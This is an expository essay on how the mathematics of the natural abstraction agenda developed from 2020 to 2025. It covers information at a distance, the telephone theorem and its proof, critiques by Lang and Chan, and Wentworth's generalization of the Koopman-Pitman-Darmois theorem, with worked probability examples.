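# How the mathematics of natural abstraction changed from 2020 to 2025, and how much of it may last

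## What is the natural abstraction agenda trying to prove?

The natural abstraction agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began publishing its mathematics in 2020, and David Lorell later joined him. They look for theorems that would explain why different minds, human or artificial, should form the same concepts. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the effort at one to ten full-time researchers. The central definitions have changed several times since 2020, so a reader may not recognise that an old blog post and a recent paper address the same question.

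To abstract, in the sense that matters to this agenda, is to replace a large system with a small summary that still supports the predictions one cares about. A gas is the standard example. A litre of air at room temperature contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete classical description would list three numbers for the position and three for the velocity of every one of them. An engineer who wants to know the pressure needs three numbers in all: the temperature, the count of molecules and the volume of the container. (This assumes the gas has had time to settle near equilibrium.)

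Physics partly explains why so little suffices. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) imagines balls bouncing elastically around a box. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume never change. Everything else about the starting arrangement soon becomes useless for predicting where the balls will be, because chaotic motion amplifies even a tiny uncertainty about their positions.

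That picture is hard to turn into a definition. Wentworth (2020), in *Public Static*, began with "queries", the questions about the low-level system that one wants answered with probabilities. An abstract model keeps all the information relevant to the queries and drops the rest. He pointed out that this definition allows any summary to count as an abstraction, because one can choose as queries only the questions that the summary answers. The speed of a single molecule would be a good abstraction of a gas for someone who asked only about that molecule. A theory of *natural* abstraction therefore needs a reason to favour certain summaries that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Wentworth first proposed keeping the information that matters to things far away, and much of the later mathematics is a search for a better criterion.

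### The hypothesis

Behind the mathematics stands the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world allows small summaries of large systems and that many kinds of mind will learn the same ones. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* Wentworth split it into three:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information relevant far away.
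- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: minds built in many different ways will arrive at nearly the same summaries and rely on them.

Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. For example, they may agree that temperature is an excellent summary of a gas, and that people use it, but doubt that a very different mind would.

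They also mix two kinds of question. What counts as the right sort of summary, and when a system has one, are questions for definitions and proofs. Whether people and trained neural networks actually carry such summaries is an empirical question. In 2021, Wentworth drew the line slightly differently, classing abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical and convergence as "more mathematical". He hoped for general theorems on which systems will learn which abstractions in which environments, though he was not yet sure what those theorems should state.

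That part was still open a year later. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, Daniel Filan asked which class of agents the hypothesis covered, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address this. He said he had recently begun to think of agents as things that optimize at a distance, which would at least explain why they care about information that travels far.

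An example from the same interview shows why competence alone does not guarantee convergence. An agent could encrypt everything it perceives, do all its internal processing on what looks like noise, and decrypt the result just before acting. It would behave optimally, but its inner workings would share no recognisable concepts with anyone else's. Something beyond good performance has to push minds toward the same concepts. Wentworth's guess was robustness, meaning that selection favours strategies that keep working when the data or the parameters shift a little. He expected learning to work this way but did not offer a proof.

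### Why he wanted a theorem

One motive was to make the hypothesis testable. In 2021 Wentworth thought the tools for a test did not exist. He had three experiments in mind. The first was to simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether only a small amount of information is relevant at a distance. The second was to check whether people recognise the summaries of that information. The third, a test of convergence, was to train a predictor in a simulated environment with known abstractions and then look for those abstractions inside the predictor. The first two require computing the summaries, and the brute-force method, which involves integrals over enormous numbers of noisy variables, is infeasible for any system big enough to be interesting. The third requires a way to check whether a trained system has learned a given abstraction.

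Wentworth planned to alternate between theory and experiment until he had an algorithm that could take any environment and return its abstractions in a standard format. He described this as a thermometer for abstractions. The hypothesis would pass if the output for the real world looked like trees and cars. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded the project, and Wentworth expected to spend at least six months on it. He and Lorell were still publishing foundational theorems in September 2025.

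Proving a theorem also tests the definition it relies on. Wentworth told Filan, while discussing the related concept of modularity, that one can usually prove *something* about a badly chosen definition, but the theorem will need overly restrictive assumptions and reach weak conclusions. This standard is relevant wherever he replaced one formalism (a set of definitions and theorems offered as the mathematical account of abstraction) with another.

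The other motive was to translate concepts between humans and AI systems. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the microscopic states that make them up. To give an AI system a goal that a human would endorse, someone has to connect the human's concepts to whatever the system uses internally. This is far easier if the two share their concepts, and researchers could then also hope to find familiar concepts inside a neural network. Otherwise, the system might predict the world very well using internal variables that correspond to nothing people have words for.

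Wentworth's favourite evidence that some strong constraint on concepts exists is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count in the AXRP interview, a learner that had to rule out every wrong way of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would need around 2 to the power of 1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must therefore start with a very short list of candidate concepts for the word. The argument is convincing for babies, but it leaves open whether a machine would start with the same list, which is what alignment researchers need to know.

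### Terms from probability and information theory

The formalisms all draw on the same few concepts. A coin and some careless clerks will do for most of the examples.

The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about its value: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after learning Y. For variables with finitely many values, it is zero exactly when Y determines X.

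The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose a clerk records the result of a fair coin toss and gets it wrong 10% of the time. The record then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates another distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero only if the two are identical. Treating the nine-in-ten coin as fair gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits per toss. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the true joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This makes KL divergence the natural way to measure how far an approximate independence is from exact.

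Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if, once you know Z, learning X or Y gives you no further information about the other: P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z) P(Y|Z). Suppose two clerks record the same coin toss, and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. Their records agree 82% of the time, so they are related. But if you know how the coin landed, seeing one clerk's record doesn't help you predict the other's.

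A Markov chain, X → Y → Z, is a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. If the second clerk never sees the coin and copies the first clerk's record, again with a 10% error rate, then the coin, the record and the copy form a Markov chain. The copy is wrong about the coin 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits of information about it. The data processing inequality states that information about the start of a chain can never increase from one variable to the next.

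A Markov blanket extends the idea from a sequence to a network. It is a set of variables whose values, once given, make the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, gives the example of a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened, so the walls and those two states together form a blanket. A complete snapshot of an isolated gas is also a blanket, between the gas's past and its future.

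A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything the data reveal about a chosen target. In symbols, G(X) is sufficient for Θ if P(Θ|X) = P(Θ|G(X)). Wentworth (2021) gives the textbook example in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, one needs only the sample mean and sample variance, no matter how many data points there are. The whole data set is always a sufficient statistic too, but it is useless as a summary, so the interesting question is how small a sufficient statistic can be.

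Last, a latent is an unobservable variable, usually written Λ, that a model adds to explain what an agent observes. For example, someone who watches many rolls of a die that may be loaded will probably posit a bias. The rolls are the observables, X₁, …, Xₙ, and the bias is the latent. The rolls are independent given the bias, which makes the bias a simple way to explain the rolls.

The translation problem can be stated exactly in terms of latents. With the right formula, a second observer who has no notion of bias can forecast each roll from a running tally of the earlier ones and match the first observer's forecasts exactly. Identical predictions therefore do not guarantee identical concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents, reasoners who revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. They assume that both agents have reached the same probability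 distribution over the observables, though their models may contain different latents, and ask under what conditions one agent can guarantee that its own latents are a function of the other's. If Λ is the first agent's latent and Λ′ the second's, and both take finitely many values, the ideal result is H(Λ|Λ′) = 0, which means that anyone who knows the second agent's latent can work out the first's.

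This is the most precise statement so far of what the agenda is trying to prove, and it is more modest than the 2021 hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents' predictions agree. The theorem does not cover how an agent learns, or whether actual brains and neural networks have latents that meet the conditions.

### The formalisms by date

Wentworth's formalisms overlapped in time. He posted the telephone theorem almost seven weeks after gKPD, and named how the two fit together as the biggest remaining question about how to represent abstractions. In his February 2022 resampling post, he still expected gKPD, combined with the new results, to make abstractions practical to compute. The dates below are dates of first publication.

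- By mid-April 2020, information at a distance: an abstraction is whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it (*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*).
- 15 July 2021, the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, or gKPD: a link between small sufficient statistics and a convenient family of probability distributions (*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*).
- 31 August 2021, the telephone theorem: a limit on what information survives a long chain of Markov blankets (*The Telephone Theorem*).
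- 13 February 2022, resampling: an abstraction is what remains after one repeatedly redraws each variable from its distribution given the others (Wentworth (2022), *Abstractions as Redundant Information*).
- 20 December 2022, minimal latents: an abstraction is the smallest latent that makes the observables independent.
- 15 May 2023, the lightcone theorem: exact independence at a finite distance, given the starting state of a resampling process.
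- Late 2023, natural latents: latents that make the observables independent and that an observer can also recover from separate parts of the system. Wentworth explained the idea for a wider audience in March 2024 (*Natural Latents: The Concepts*), with a gas's average energy as one of the examples, and the paper with Lorell followed on 4 September 2025.

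## What did the telephone theorem show about information at a distance?

Wentworth's 2020 definition makes distance the test of what belongs in a summary, and *Public Static* has the formal version. Let X be some chunk of the world and Y any set of variables far from it. A function f(X) is an adequate summary of X if, for every such Y,

P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X)).

Someone who knows f(X) can then predict distant events as well as someone who knows every detail of X. Y is "far" from X, whatever the physical distance, when the two can affect each other only through many noisy variables in between, which wipe out the fine detail. When a person types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor have no effect beyond a few microns, and only the binary values they represent reach the screen. Likewise, an astronomer predicting the path of the Sun can treat another star as a point with a mass,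 a momentum and a position.

The definition extends to many chunks at once. If X₁, …, X_k are all far from one another and each has an adequate summary, then the chunks are independent given their summaries:

P(X₁, …, X_k | f₁(X₁), …, f_k(X_k)) = P(X₁|f₁(X₁)) × … × P(X_k|f_k(X_k)).

So whatever distant chunks have in common must show up in their summaries. Wentworth found this version the most useful for his own thinking.

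For any particular Y, the smallest adequate summary of X is the forecast, the function that maps each possible value x to the distribution P(Y|X = x). Any adequate summary must determine at least this function. But the forecast might be nearly as complicated as X, and it might be infeasible to compute. In 2021 Wentworth ran a simulation to investigate this.

### The linear experiment

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth built a Bayes net of 50,000 random variables, with arrows running from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) plus independent Gaussian noise, so every computation could be done with matrix arithmetic. He arranged the network as a flat mesh of triangles so that most pairs of variables were many steps apart, as in physical space.

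He then picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and checked how many numbers a summary of the first would need to predict the second. In a linear Gaussian system, this count can be calculated from the covariance matrix between the neighbourhoods. A singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into pairs of weighted sums, one from each neighbourhood. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the two sums vary together, and the summary needs one number for each nonzero singular value.

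The five largest singular values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. Wentworth thought that all values from about 0.001 down were probably rounding error. That left about three summary variables, and seven at most, for a neighbourhood of more than a hundred variables. The same list appears in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, his slides for a talk.

A third neighbourhood gave a similar count, probably three and at most eight. More importantly, the first neighbourhood's two leading summary variables for predicting the second were almost the same as its two for predicting the third, with correlations of about 0.996. We would expect this if the abstraction belongs to the neighbourhood itself and doesn't depend on where it is observed from.

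Wentworth checked whether the summary was just the boundary of the neighbourhood, since the boundary variables form a Markov blanket around the interior. When he enlarged a neighbourhood step by step, the boundary kept growing while the number of summary variables stayed flat, which suggests that the summary is not just the boundary.

The network's geometry mattered more. When the links between variables were chosen at random, every variable was within a few steps of every other, and the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched only some of the time. The weights also mattered, because noise destroys all information over a distance when they are small, and a single pattern dominates the network when they are large. Wentworth set them at the boundary between these two regimes, reasoning that a network that abstracts well there should abstract well anywhere.

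The count of three warrants some caution because covariance, unlike information, depends on the scale of the variables. A combination of variables that hardly varies can still carry a good deal of information about a distant neighbourhood, yet its singular value may be too small to distinguish from rounding error when another singular value is 599,000. The experiment is good evidence that a few patterns dominate, but weaker evidence that everything else is irrelevant.

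The setting was also an easy one. Wentworth expected the method to work for systems with little noise and no chaos, which in practice means systems with friction in most of their moving parts. A gas is chaotic, so it falls outside this group. *Gaussian Natural Latents*, which later returned to Gaussian variables with newer definitions, calls them "the easy toy case".

Wentworth had planned to analyse chaotic systems one small region at a time. Almost any smooth system is approximately linear within a small enough region, and he hoped to calculate from each region which information chaos would erase. The plan failed within months because chaos does not show up in a small region. A chaotic trajectory leaves the region and travels a long way before returning close to where it started, and no linear approximation around the starting point covers that whole path. Wentworth could measure locally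 how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, but he could not tell which information would eventually disappear.

He made more progress with a result he had already discarded. While looking for a general version of the conserved quantities of physics, he had proved that two parts of a system carry exactly the same information about a third only if some quantity is exactly equal in both. He put the result aside because he wanted results for noisy systems, where exact equalities seemed too special. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he noticed that information about the centre cannot increase from one blanket to the next, so it must eventually level off. Once it has, the discarded result applies.

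### The theorem and its proof

Someone could try to work out a toaster's temperature from the air on the other side of the kitchen. Let M₀ be the toaster's temperature, M₁ the state of the layer of air around it, M₂ the state of the next layer out, and so on. If each layer is a Markov blanket that encloses all the earlier ones, the layers form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …. The air gets cooler with distance, but a predictable drop in temperature loses no information because an observer can correct for it, whereas unpredictable air currents do lose information.

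The theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Once a layer has lost information, later layers cannot recover it. A listener who mishears a sentence can ask the speaker to repeat it, but only because the speaker still remembers it, so the information was never lost. A layer is a Markov blanket only if it covers every route from the inside to the outside, so in a conversation it would have to include the speaker's memory.

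Let M_n be the state of layer n, and let f_n(M_n) be the probability distribution of M₀ given M_n. The telephone theorem shows that f_n(M_n) contains all the information that layer n has about M₀, and that f_n(M_n) and f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) come to agree as n grows.

The proof below follows *The Telephone Theorem*, with the algebra filled in from Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*.

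1. By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;M_{n+1}) ≤ I(M₀;M_n). Information about M₀ never rises along the chain.

2. Mutual information cannot be negative. A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero converges, provided it starts out finite. So I(M₀;M_n) approaches some limit, possibly zero, and the loss from each layer to the next shrinks towards nothing.

3. Suppose that two neighbouring layers lose nothing at all, so that I(M₀;M_n) = I(M₀;M_{n+1}). Adding M_{n+1} to M_n brings no new information about M₀, because the chain runs through M_n. It follows that I(M₀;M_n|M_{n+1}) = I(M₀;M_n) − I(M₀;M_{n+1}) = 0. In words, M_n adds nothing about M₀ once one knows M_{n+1}, just as M_{n+1} adds nothing once one knows M_n.

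4. Now take any state m of layer n and any state m′ of layer n+1 that can occur together. The forecast of M₀ from both is P(M₀|m, m′). By step 3 it equals P(M₀|m′), and by the Markov chain it also equals P(M₀|m). Hence P(M₀|m) = P(M₀|m′), which means that f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability 1.

5. To see that the forecast is an adequate summary, group together all the states of layer n that lead to the same forecast p. Someone who knows only the group averages over its members, and the average of many copies of p is p. So P(M₀|f_n(M_n)) = P(M₀|M_n).

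Wentworth calls the equation in step 4 a deterministic constraint, because a quantity computed from one layer exactly determines a quantity computed from the next. In the telephone game, the length of the message survives if each whisper has exactly as many words as the one before. In a box of gas, where the layers are snapshots at successive times, the energy, molecule count and volume survive. The converse of step 4 also holds, so if two layers share such a quantity and it carries everything each of them reveals about M₀, no information about M₀ is lost between them. Lang proved both directions for variables with finitely many values.

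### Converging without becoming equal

Steps 3 and 4 require the loss between two layers to be exactly zero, but steps 1 and 2 guarantee only that it tends to zero. Wentworth knew this and explained that a constraint may hold only approximately at each layer, as long as the approximation keeps improving, but his appendix covered only the exact case. Lang pointed out that information can keep falling slowly forever, and that the post had neither a proof nor a precise statement for that case.

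The careless clerks from earlier show the difference if their line goes on forever, with each clerk copying the previous record and making a mistake 10% of the time. Someone who sees the nth record should give the recorded side a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls to about 55% by the tenth. The forecasts approach 50% whichever way the coin landed, so they come to agree, but the forecast from one record never exactly equals the forecast from the next. Since the chance of exact equality is zero at every step, the theorem does not imply that this chance approaches 1, though it would be natural to read it that way.

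Lawrence Chan supplied the missing proof in 2023, for discrete variables and for continuous ones with a probability density. Because the mutual information converges, for any small ε there is a layer beyond which the total remaining loss is below ε. By the identity in step 3, I(M₀;M_n|M_{n+k}) is then below ε for every k. This quantity is a KL divergence that measures how far M₀ and M_n are from being independent given M_{n+k}. When it is tiny, the two are nearly independent, and the argument of step 4 works with approximate equalities in place of exact ones. The forecasts converge in probability, which means that for any tolerance, the chance that f_n(M_n) differs from its limit by more than the tolerance goes to zero.

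Lévy's downward theorem, a standard textbook result in probability theory, already guarantees this convergence, so it is less of a discovery than it might seem. Because of the Markov property, P(M₀|M_n) is also the forecast from layer n *and everything beyond it*. Moving outward therefore discards evidence one layer at a time, and the theorem says that forecasts from such a shrinking body of evidence converge with probability 1, even if the mutual information is infinite. The limit is the best forecast from whatever evidence remains no matter how many layers one discards.

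### Copying string

In Wentworth's best example, information survives even though no exact constraint ever exists. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each new piece differs in length from the original by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The person then cuts two copies of each new piece, with fresh errors from the same distribution, throws away the pieces they copied, and repeats the process. The 2ⁿ strings after n rounds form layer n.

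No string has the same length as its parent. The average of a layer does better. When one passes from layer n−1 to layer n, the average picks up the mean of 2ⁿ independent errors, which has variance σ²/2ⁿ. Summed over all the rounds, the average of layer n equals the original length plus noise with variance

σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ).

All the strings in a layer are related to the original in the same way, so the best estimate weights them equally, and their average contains all the layer's information about the starting length. The noise in this estimate grows with every round but never exceeds σ. In the limit, all the strings in a layer together give the same amount of information about the starting length as one direct copy of the original.

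The table gives some values, assuming the original length was itself uncertain and normally distributed with variance 3σ². The last column is for a single line of strings, with one copy per round.

| Round | Strings | Noise in the average | Typical gap to the next round's average | Information about the original | Information with one copy per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71σ | 0.50σ | 1.40 bits | 1.00 bits |
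| 2 | 4 | 0.87σ | 0.35σ | 1.16 bits | 0.66 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 0.94σ | 0.25σ | 1.07 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.00σ | 0.02σ | 1.00 bits | 0.19 bits |

Errors accumulate without limit when there is only one copy per round, and the information is lost. With two copies per round, the averages of successive layers get closer until they are practically equal, and one bit is preserved forever. The average is the deterministic constraint in this system, but it becomes deterministic only in the limit.

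Wentworth suspected that every constraint of this kind is an average over many independent errors, but this is false if taken literally. If the first clerk makes a mistake 10% of the time, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, about a third of a bit of information about the coin survives down the whole line, even though there is only ever one record and so nothing to average. The guess remains plausible for systems that follow the same rule at every layer, as physical ones do.

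### Lang's objections

By May 2023, Wentworth had used the telephone theorem as his main foundation for about a year and a half, as he wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2023). It seemed to offer a way around the intractable computation. Finding a deterministic constraint means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than computing the integrals by brute force, and the constraint functions take far less space to store than a full table of probabilities. The theorem also holds for any nested sequence of blankets, so Wentworth could treat distance in space, or in any other direction through a causal network, the way physicists treat time when they use conserved quantities to describe what a gas will look like much later. He also hoped the constraints would turn out to be the features in an exponential family, which would have connected the theorem to gKPD.

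Lang was less impressed in his comment on *The Telephone Theorem*. His summary, which he called uncharitable, was that to predict M₀ from M_n it is enough to keep the distribution of M₀ given M_n, which is true almost by definition, and that one cannot keep losing information forever. He found the mathematics close to a tautology, but added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that the proof had not been trivial to him.

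This seems a fair description of what Wentworth proved. The function f_n exists for every Markov chain because it is the forecast of M₀, which nobody could compute to begin with. Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted to replace the forecast with something like the pressure of a gas or the average of a set of measurements. He had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system, and the theorem includes no method for finding them.

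When the constraints are exact, the theorem narrows the search. If no information is lost between two layers, all of it is carried by a quantity that either layer determines exactly, so one can look for such quantities in two neighbouring layers without knowing anything about M₀. When the constraints are approximate, two neighbouring layers are not enough. The first record is equally reliable whether the clerks always err 10% of the time or their error rate keeps halving, yet the information is eventually lost in the first case and some of it lasts in the second. An algorithm that uses only nearby layers would have to guess which approximate constraints will keep improving, and the string example suggests that approximate constraints are common wherever a system makes many copies.

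Lang also objected to the theorem's direction. He calls M_n the sender of information, because it is the evidence, and M₀ the receiver, because it is what one wants to predict. The theorem keeps the receiver fixed and moves the sender ever further away. The 2020 definition instead starts from one nearby system and requires a single summary of it that serves for predicting *any* distant variable. Wentworth had concluded that the summaries people use are estimates of deterministic constraints in the systems around them. But as Lang noted, the theorem doesn't show that one can throw away any detail of a nearby object if one wants to predict many different things far away.

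This can be partly repaired within a single chain. The distribution of M_{n+1} given M₀ follows from the distribution of M_n given M₀, so any two states of M₀ that lead to the same forecast for one layer also lead to the same forecast for every later layer. The number of distinctions worth keeping therefore cannot grow with distance, but it need not shrink much. In the line of clerks, heads and tails lead to slightly different forecasts at every step, even when almost no information is left. A toaster also belongs to many chains at once. The air, the wiring and the memory of whoever used it last may each require a different summary, and many small summaries can add up to a large one. The linear experiment directly compared two vantage points, with encouraging results, but the theorem has no counterpart to that comparison.

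### Are the summaries small?

The abstractability claim in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* holds only if these summaries are small for most systems, and Wentworth later cited the telephone theorem as support for it. He wrote that the theorem implies distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, and he once described the claim that such summaries exist as basically proved.

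The theorem places no limit on the size of the summary. If every clerk in a line copies a million-bit file without error, all the conditions hold, the forecasts agree perfectly from one layer to the next, and the summary is a million bits long. The summary could also be very long for a gas. If the molecules obeyed exact, reversible classical laws with no outside disturbance, a complete snapshot at any time would determine every earlier one, so the conserved information about the starting state of a litre of air would consist of about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers, six for each molecule. Wentworth's version of the example avoids this because quantum uncertainty, amplified by chaos, keeps adding noise. The short list of energy, molecule count and volume comes from the physics of gases, and the telephone theorem only explains why a short list is enough once the noise has destroyed all other information.

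Other physical systems have many more of these constraints. A stone tablet can preserve an inscription for thousands of years, and each preserved letter is a constraint between the tablet's earlier and later states. Solids, magnetic disks and DNA all store many stable pieces of information at once.

In 2023, Wentworth withdrew the claim in reply to critics. He said he had been overexcited and had put it too strongly. For a while, intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as practically implying low-dimensional ones. He conceded that he had not given others a reason to believe this and that it was arguably false in general. He also agreed with a separate criticism, that the theorem covers only an infinite limit while people use abstractions at ordinary distances.

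The claim that summaries are small therefore rests on observation. In his slides in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth presents it as an empirical finding that has to be true fairly often for science to work at all. He also words it more weakly than in the original hypothesis, saying that one *can pick* the chunks of the world so that their summaries are small. Scientists look for such chunks, so their success shows that good ones exist, but not that most systems have small summaries. The linear experiment is more direct evidence, since Wentworth picked its neighbourhoods at random, though it covers only one simple kind of system.

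Wentworth had been more careful about this at first. When a reader of the telephone post asked how gKPD fitted in, he explained that the older theorem assumes low-dimensional long-range correlations, so he still needed some common condition that would guarantee them. He wrote that one way to guarantee them would be if the deterministic constraints had few dimensions.

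## Why was the exponential-family claim given up?

The telephone theorem describes which information travels far. But using an abstraction also requires a compact way to write down what it implies about all the low-level details. Starting in July 2021, Wentworth tried to derive one from a theorem that statisticians had proved in the 1930s. He conjectured that, given its abstractions, a system's details follow an exponential-family distribution, which takes little space to store. He generalized the old theorem to the networks he cared about, but his argument connecting it to abstraction broke down. By March 2023 he thought the conjecture was probably false.

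### The classical theorem

Bernard Koopman, E. J. G. Pitman and Georges Darmois asked when a sufficient statistic can stay the same size while the data pile up. Their theorem concerns independent samples X₁, …, Xₙ from one distribution with an unknown parameter Θ. A sufficient statistic with a fixed number of dimensions exists, however many samples arrive, if and only if the distribution has the form

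P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[f(Θ) · Σₖ g(Xₖ)] · Πₖ h(Xₖ).

The function g lists the *features* of a sample, f(Θ) gives each feature a *multiplier*, h is a base term, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data and Θ appear together only in the product of f(Θ) and the summed features, so the summed features are a sufficient statistic.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the features are x and x², and the multipliers are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). Summing each feature over the samples gives two numbers, which together are equivalent to the sample mean and variance.

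The Cauchy distribution looks similar, a symmetric hump with much heavier tails, but its samples can't be summarised so compactly. Its density around a centre θ is 1/(π[1 + (x − θ)²]), so the likelihood of n samples is, up to a constant, one divided by the polynomial Π[1 + (xₖ − θ)²]. This polynomial in θ has roots xₖ ± √−1, so the likelihood function determines every sample value, though not the order of the samples. A sufficient statistic for n Cauchy samples therefore has to preserve all n values.

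The theorem has two further conditions. First, the range of possible values must not depend on the parameter. Wentworth's 2021 post left this condition out, and a reader supplied it. For example, if samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest sample is a one-number sufficient statistic, but the distribution is not in an exponential family. Second, the statistic must be reasonably smooth. Otherwise one could pack any number of samples into a single number by interleaving their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324.

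Cook's *Sufficient statistic paradox* recounts a puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis drew from the theorem in 1988. Statistics is useful because it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers, yet the theorem seems to permit this only if the distributions found in nature all belong to a narrow class, which nobody believes. To resolve the puzzle, Diaconis suggested that the summary might grow with the data, or that it might keep only *approximately* all the information.

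### From samples to networks

Wentworth's generalization, gKPD, requires the variables to be sparsely connected, meaning that each one interacts directly with only a few others, but they can be dependent and have different distributions. Wentworth proved it for Bayes nets. Leon Lang later wrote a more careful proof, though some smoothness conditions still need to be specified, and extended the theorem to networks without arrows. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), a review of the agenda by Erik Jenner, Lang and Lawrence Chan, states that version as follows:

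Let X consist of n continuous variables whose distribution, given Θ, is a product of positive local factors:

P(X|Θ) = Πᵢ ψᵢ(X_Nᵢ|Θ).

Each factor ψᵢ depends on a small set of variables, X_Nᵢ. Suppose that X has a D-dimensional sufficient statistic for Θ, with D much smaller than n. Then there is a limited set E of exceptional factors such that

P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp[U(Θ)ᵀ Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ(X_Nᵢ)] · h(X) · Π_{i∈E} ψᵢ(X_Nᵢ|Θ).

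The base term h involves only variables from the ordinary factors. Those factors depend on Θ only through the multipliers U(Θ), which number at most D. The exceptional factors can depend on Θ in any way.

The theorem has to allow exceptions, as an example shows. Suppose a thousand instruments measure the same quantity with normal errors of known size, and one more measures it with a Cauchy error. Together, the Cauchy reading and the sum of the normal readings form a two-dimensional sufficient statistic. The joint distribution has exponential form except for the factor from the Cauchy reading.

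If the variables are independent given Θ, there are at most D exceptions. In a network, the exceptions come in whole neighbourhoods. If each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents), there are fewer than k²D exceptions. Wentworth's example is a circuit in which every gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates, so k is 6. A ten-dimensional summary then allows fewer than 360 exceptions, even in a circuit with a million gates. The example only illustrates how to count connections, because the output of a real logic gate is not a continuous variable. In a network where one variable is directly connected to all the others, every variable could be an exception, and the theorem would be empty.

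### How the proof works

1. A sufficient statistic determines the probability of every value θ given the data. These probabilities are therefore a function of D numbers.

2. Pick a reference value θ₀ and take the logarithm of the odds of each θ against it. By Bayes' rule, the result is a term from the prior plus L(θ) = ln[P(X|θ)/P(X|θ₀)]. The prior does not depend on the data, so the whole curve L is also a function of D numbers.

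3. The distribution is a product of local factors, so L is a sum of local terms. Wentworth calls the requirement that such a sum pass through D numbers an additive summary equation, and he worked out what its solutions must look like in a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*.

4. If one nudges a single variable, the curve L changes shape in a particular way, which one can think of as a direction. Since L depends on only D numbers, nudging all the variables in turn can never produce more than D independent directions. Choose values of X where the number of directions is as large as it ever gets, and choose a set B of at most D variables whose nudges produce all of them.

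5. The directions that come from B depend only on B and its neighbours. Hold those fixed and change everything else at will. The directions from B stay the same, and no other variable can push L in a new direction, because that would exceed the maximum. So every variable away from B always moves L along the same few directions.

6. Add up all the movements. The terms that do not involve the fixed variables contribute a sum of local features, multiplied by a fixed set of at most D directions. Taking exponentials gives the exponential form, and the remaining terms are the exceptions.

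The two textbook cases illustrate this. Normal samples can change L in only two directions, one for x and one for x², while each distinct Cauchy sample changes it in a different direction.

When all the variables are interchangeable, one can swap an exceptional variable with an ordinary one, so the exceptional variable must have exponential form too. For independent samples from one distribution, this gives a stronger version of the classical theorem. The original concerns a summary that stays small as the data grow without limit, whereas Wentworth's version needs only a single sample size at which the summary has fewer dimensions than the data. Letting the summary grow does not resolve Diaconis's puzzle in this setting, because any exact, smooth summary that has even one dimension fewer than the data forces the exponential form.

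The converse is slightly weaker. For independent variables, a D-dimensional statistic implies the form above, but the form guarantees only a statistic with up to 2D dimensions, D for the summed features and D to copy out the exceptional variables. In *The Additive Summary Equation*, Wentworth stated that this gap can be closed for independent variables, but he left the proof as an exercise and advised readers not to do it. The gap is wider in networks, where whole neighbourhoods must be copied out, but it hardly matters when n is thousands of times larger than D.

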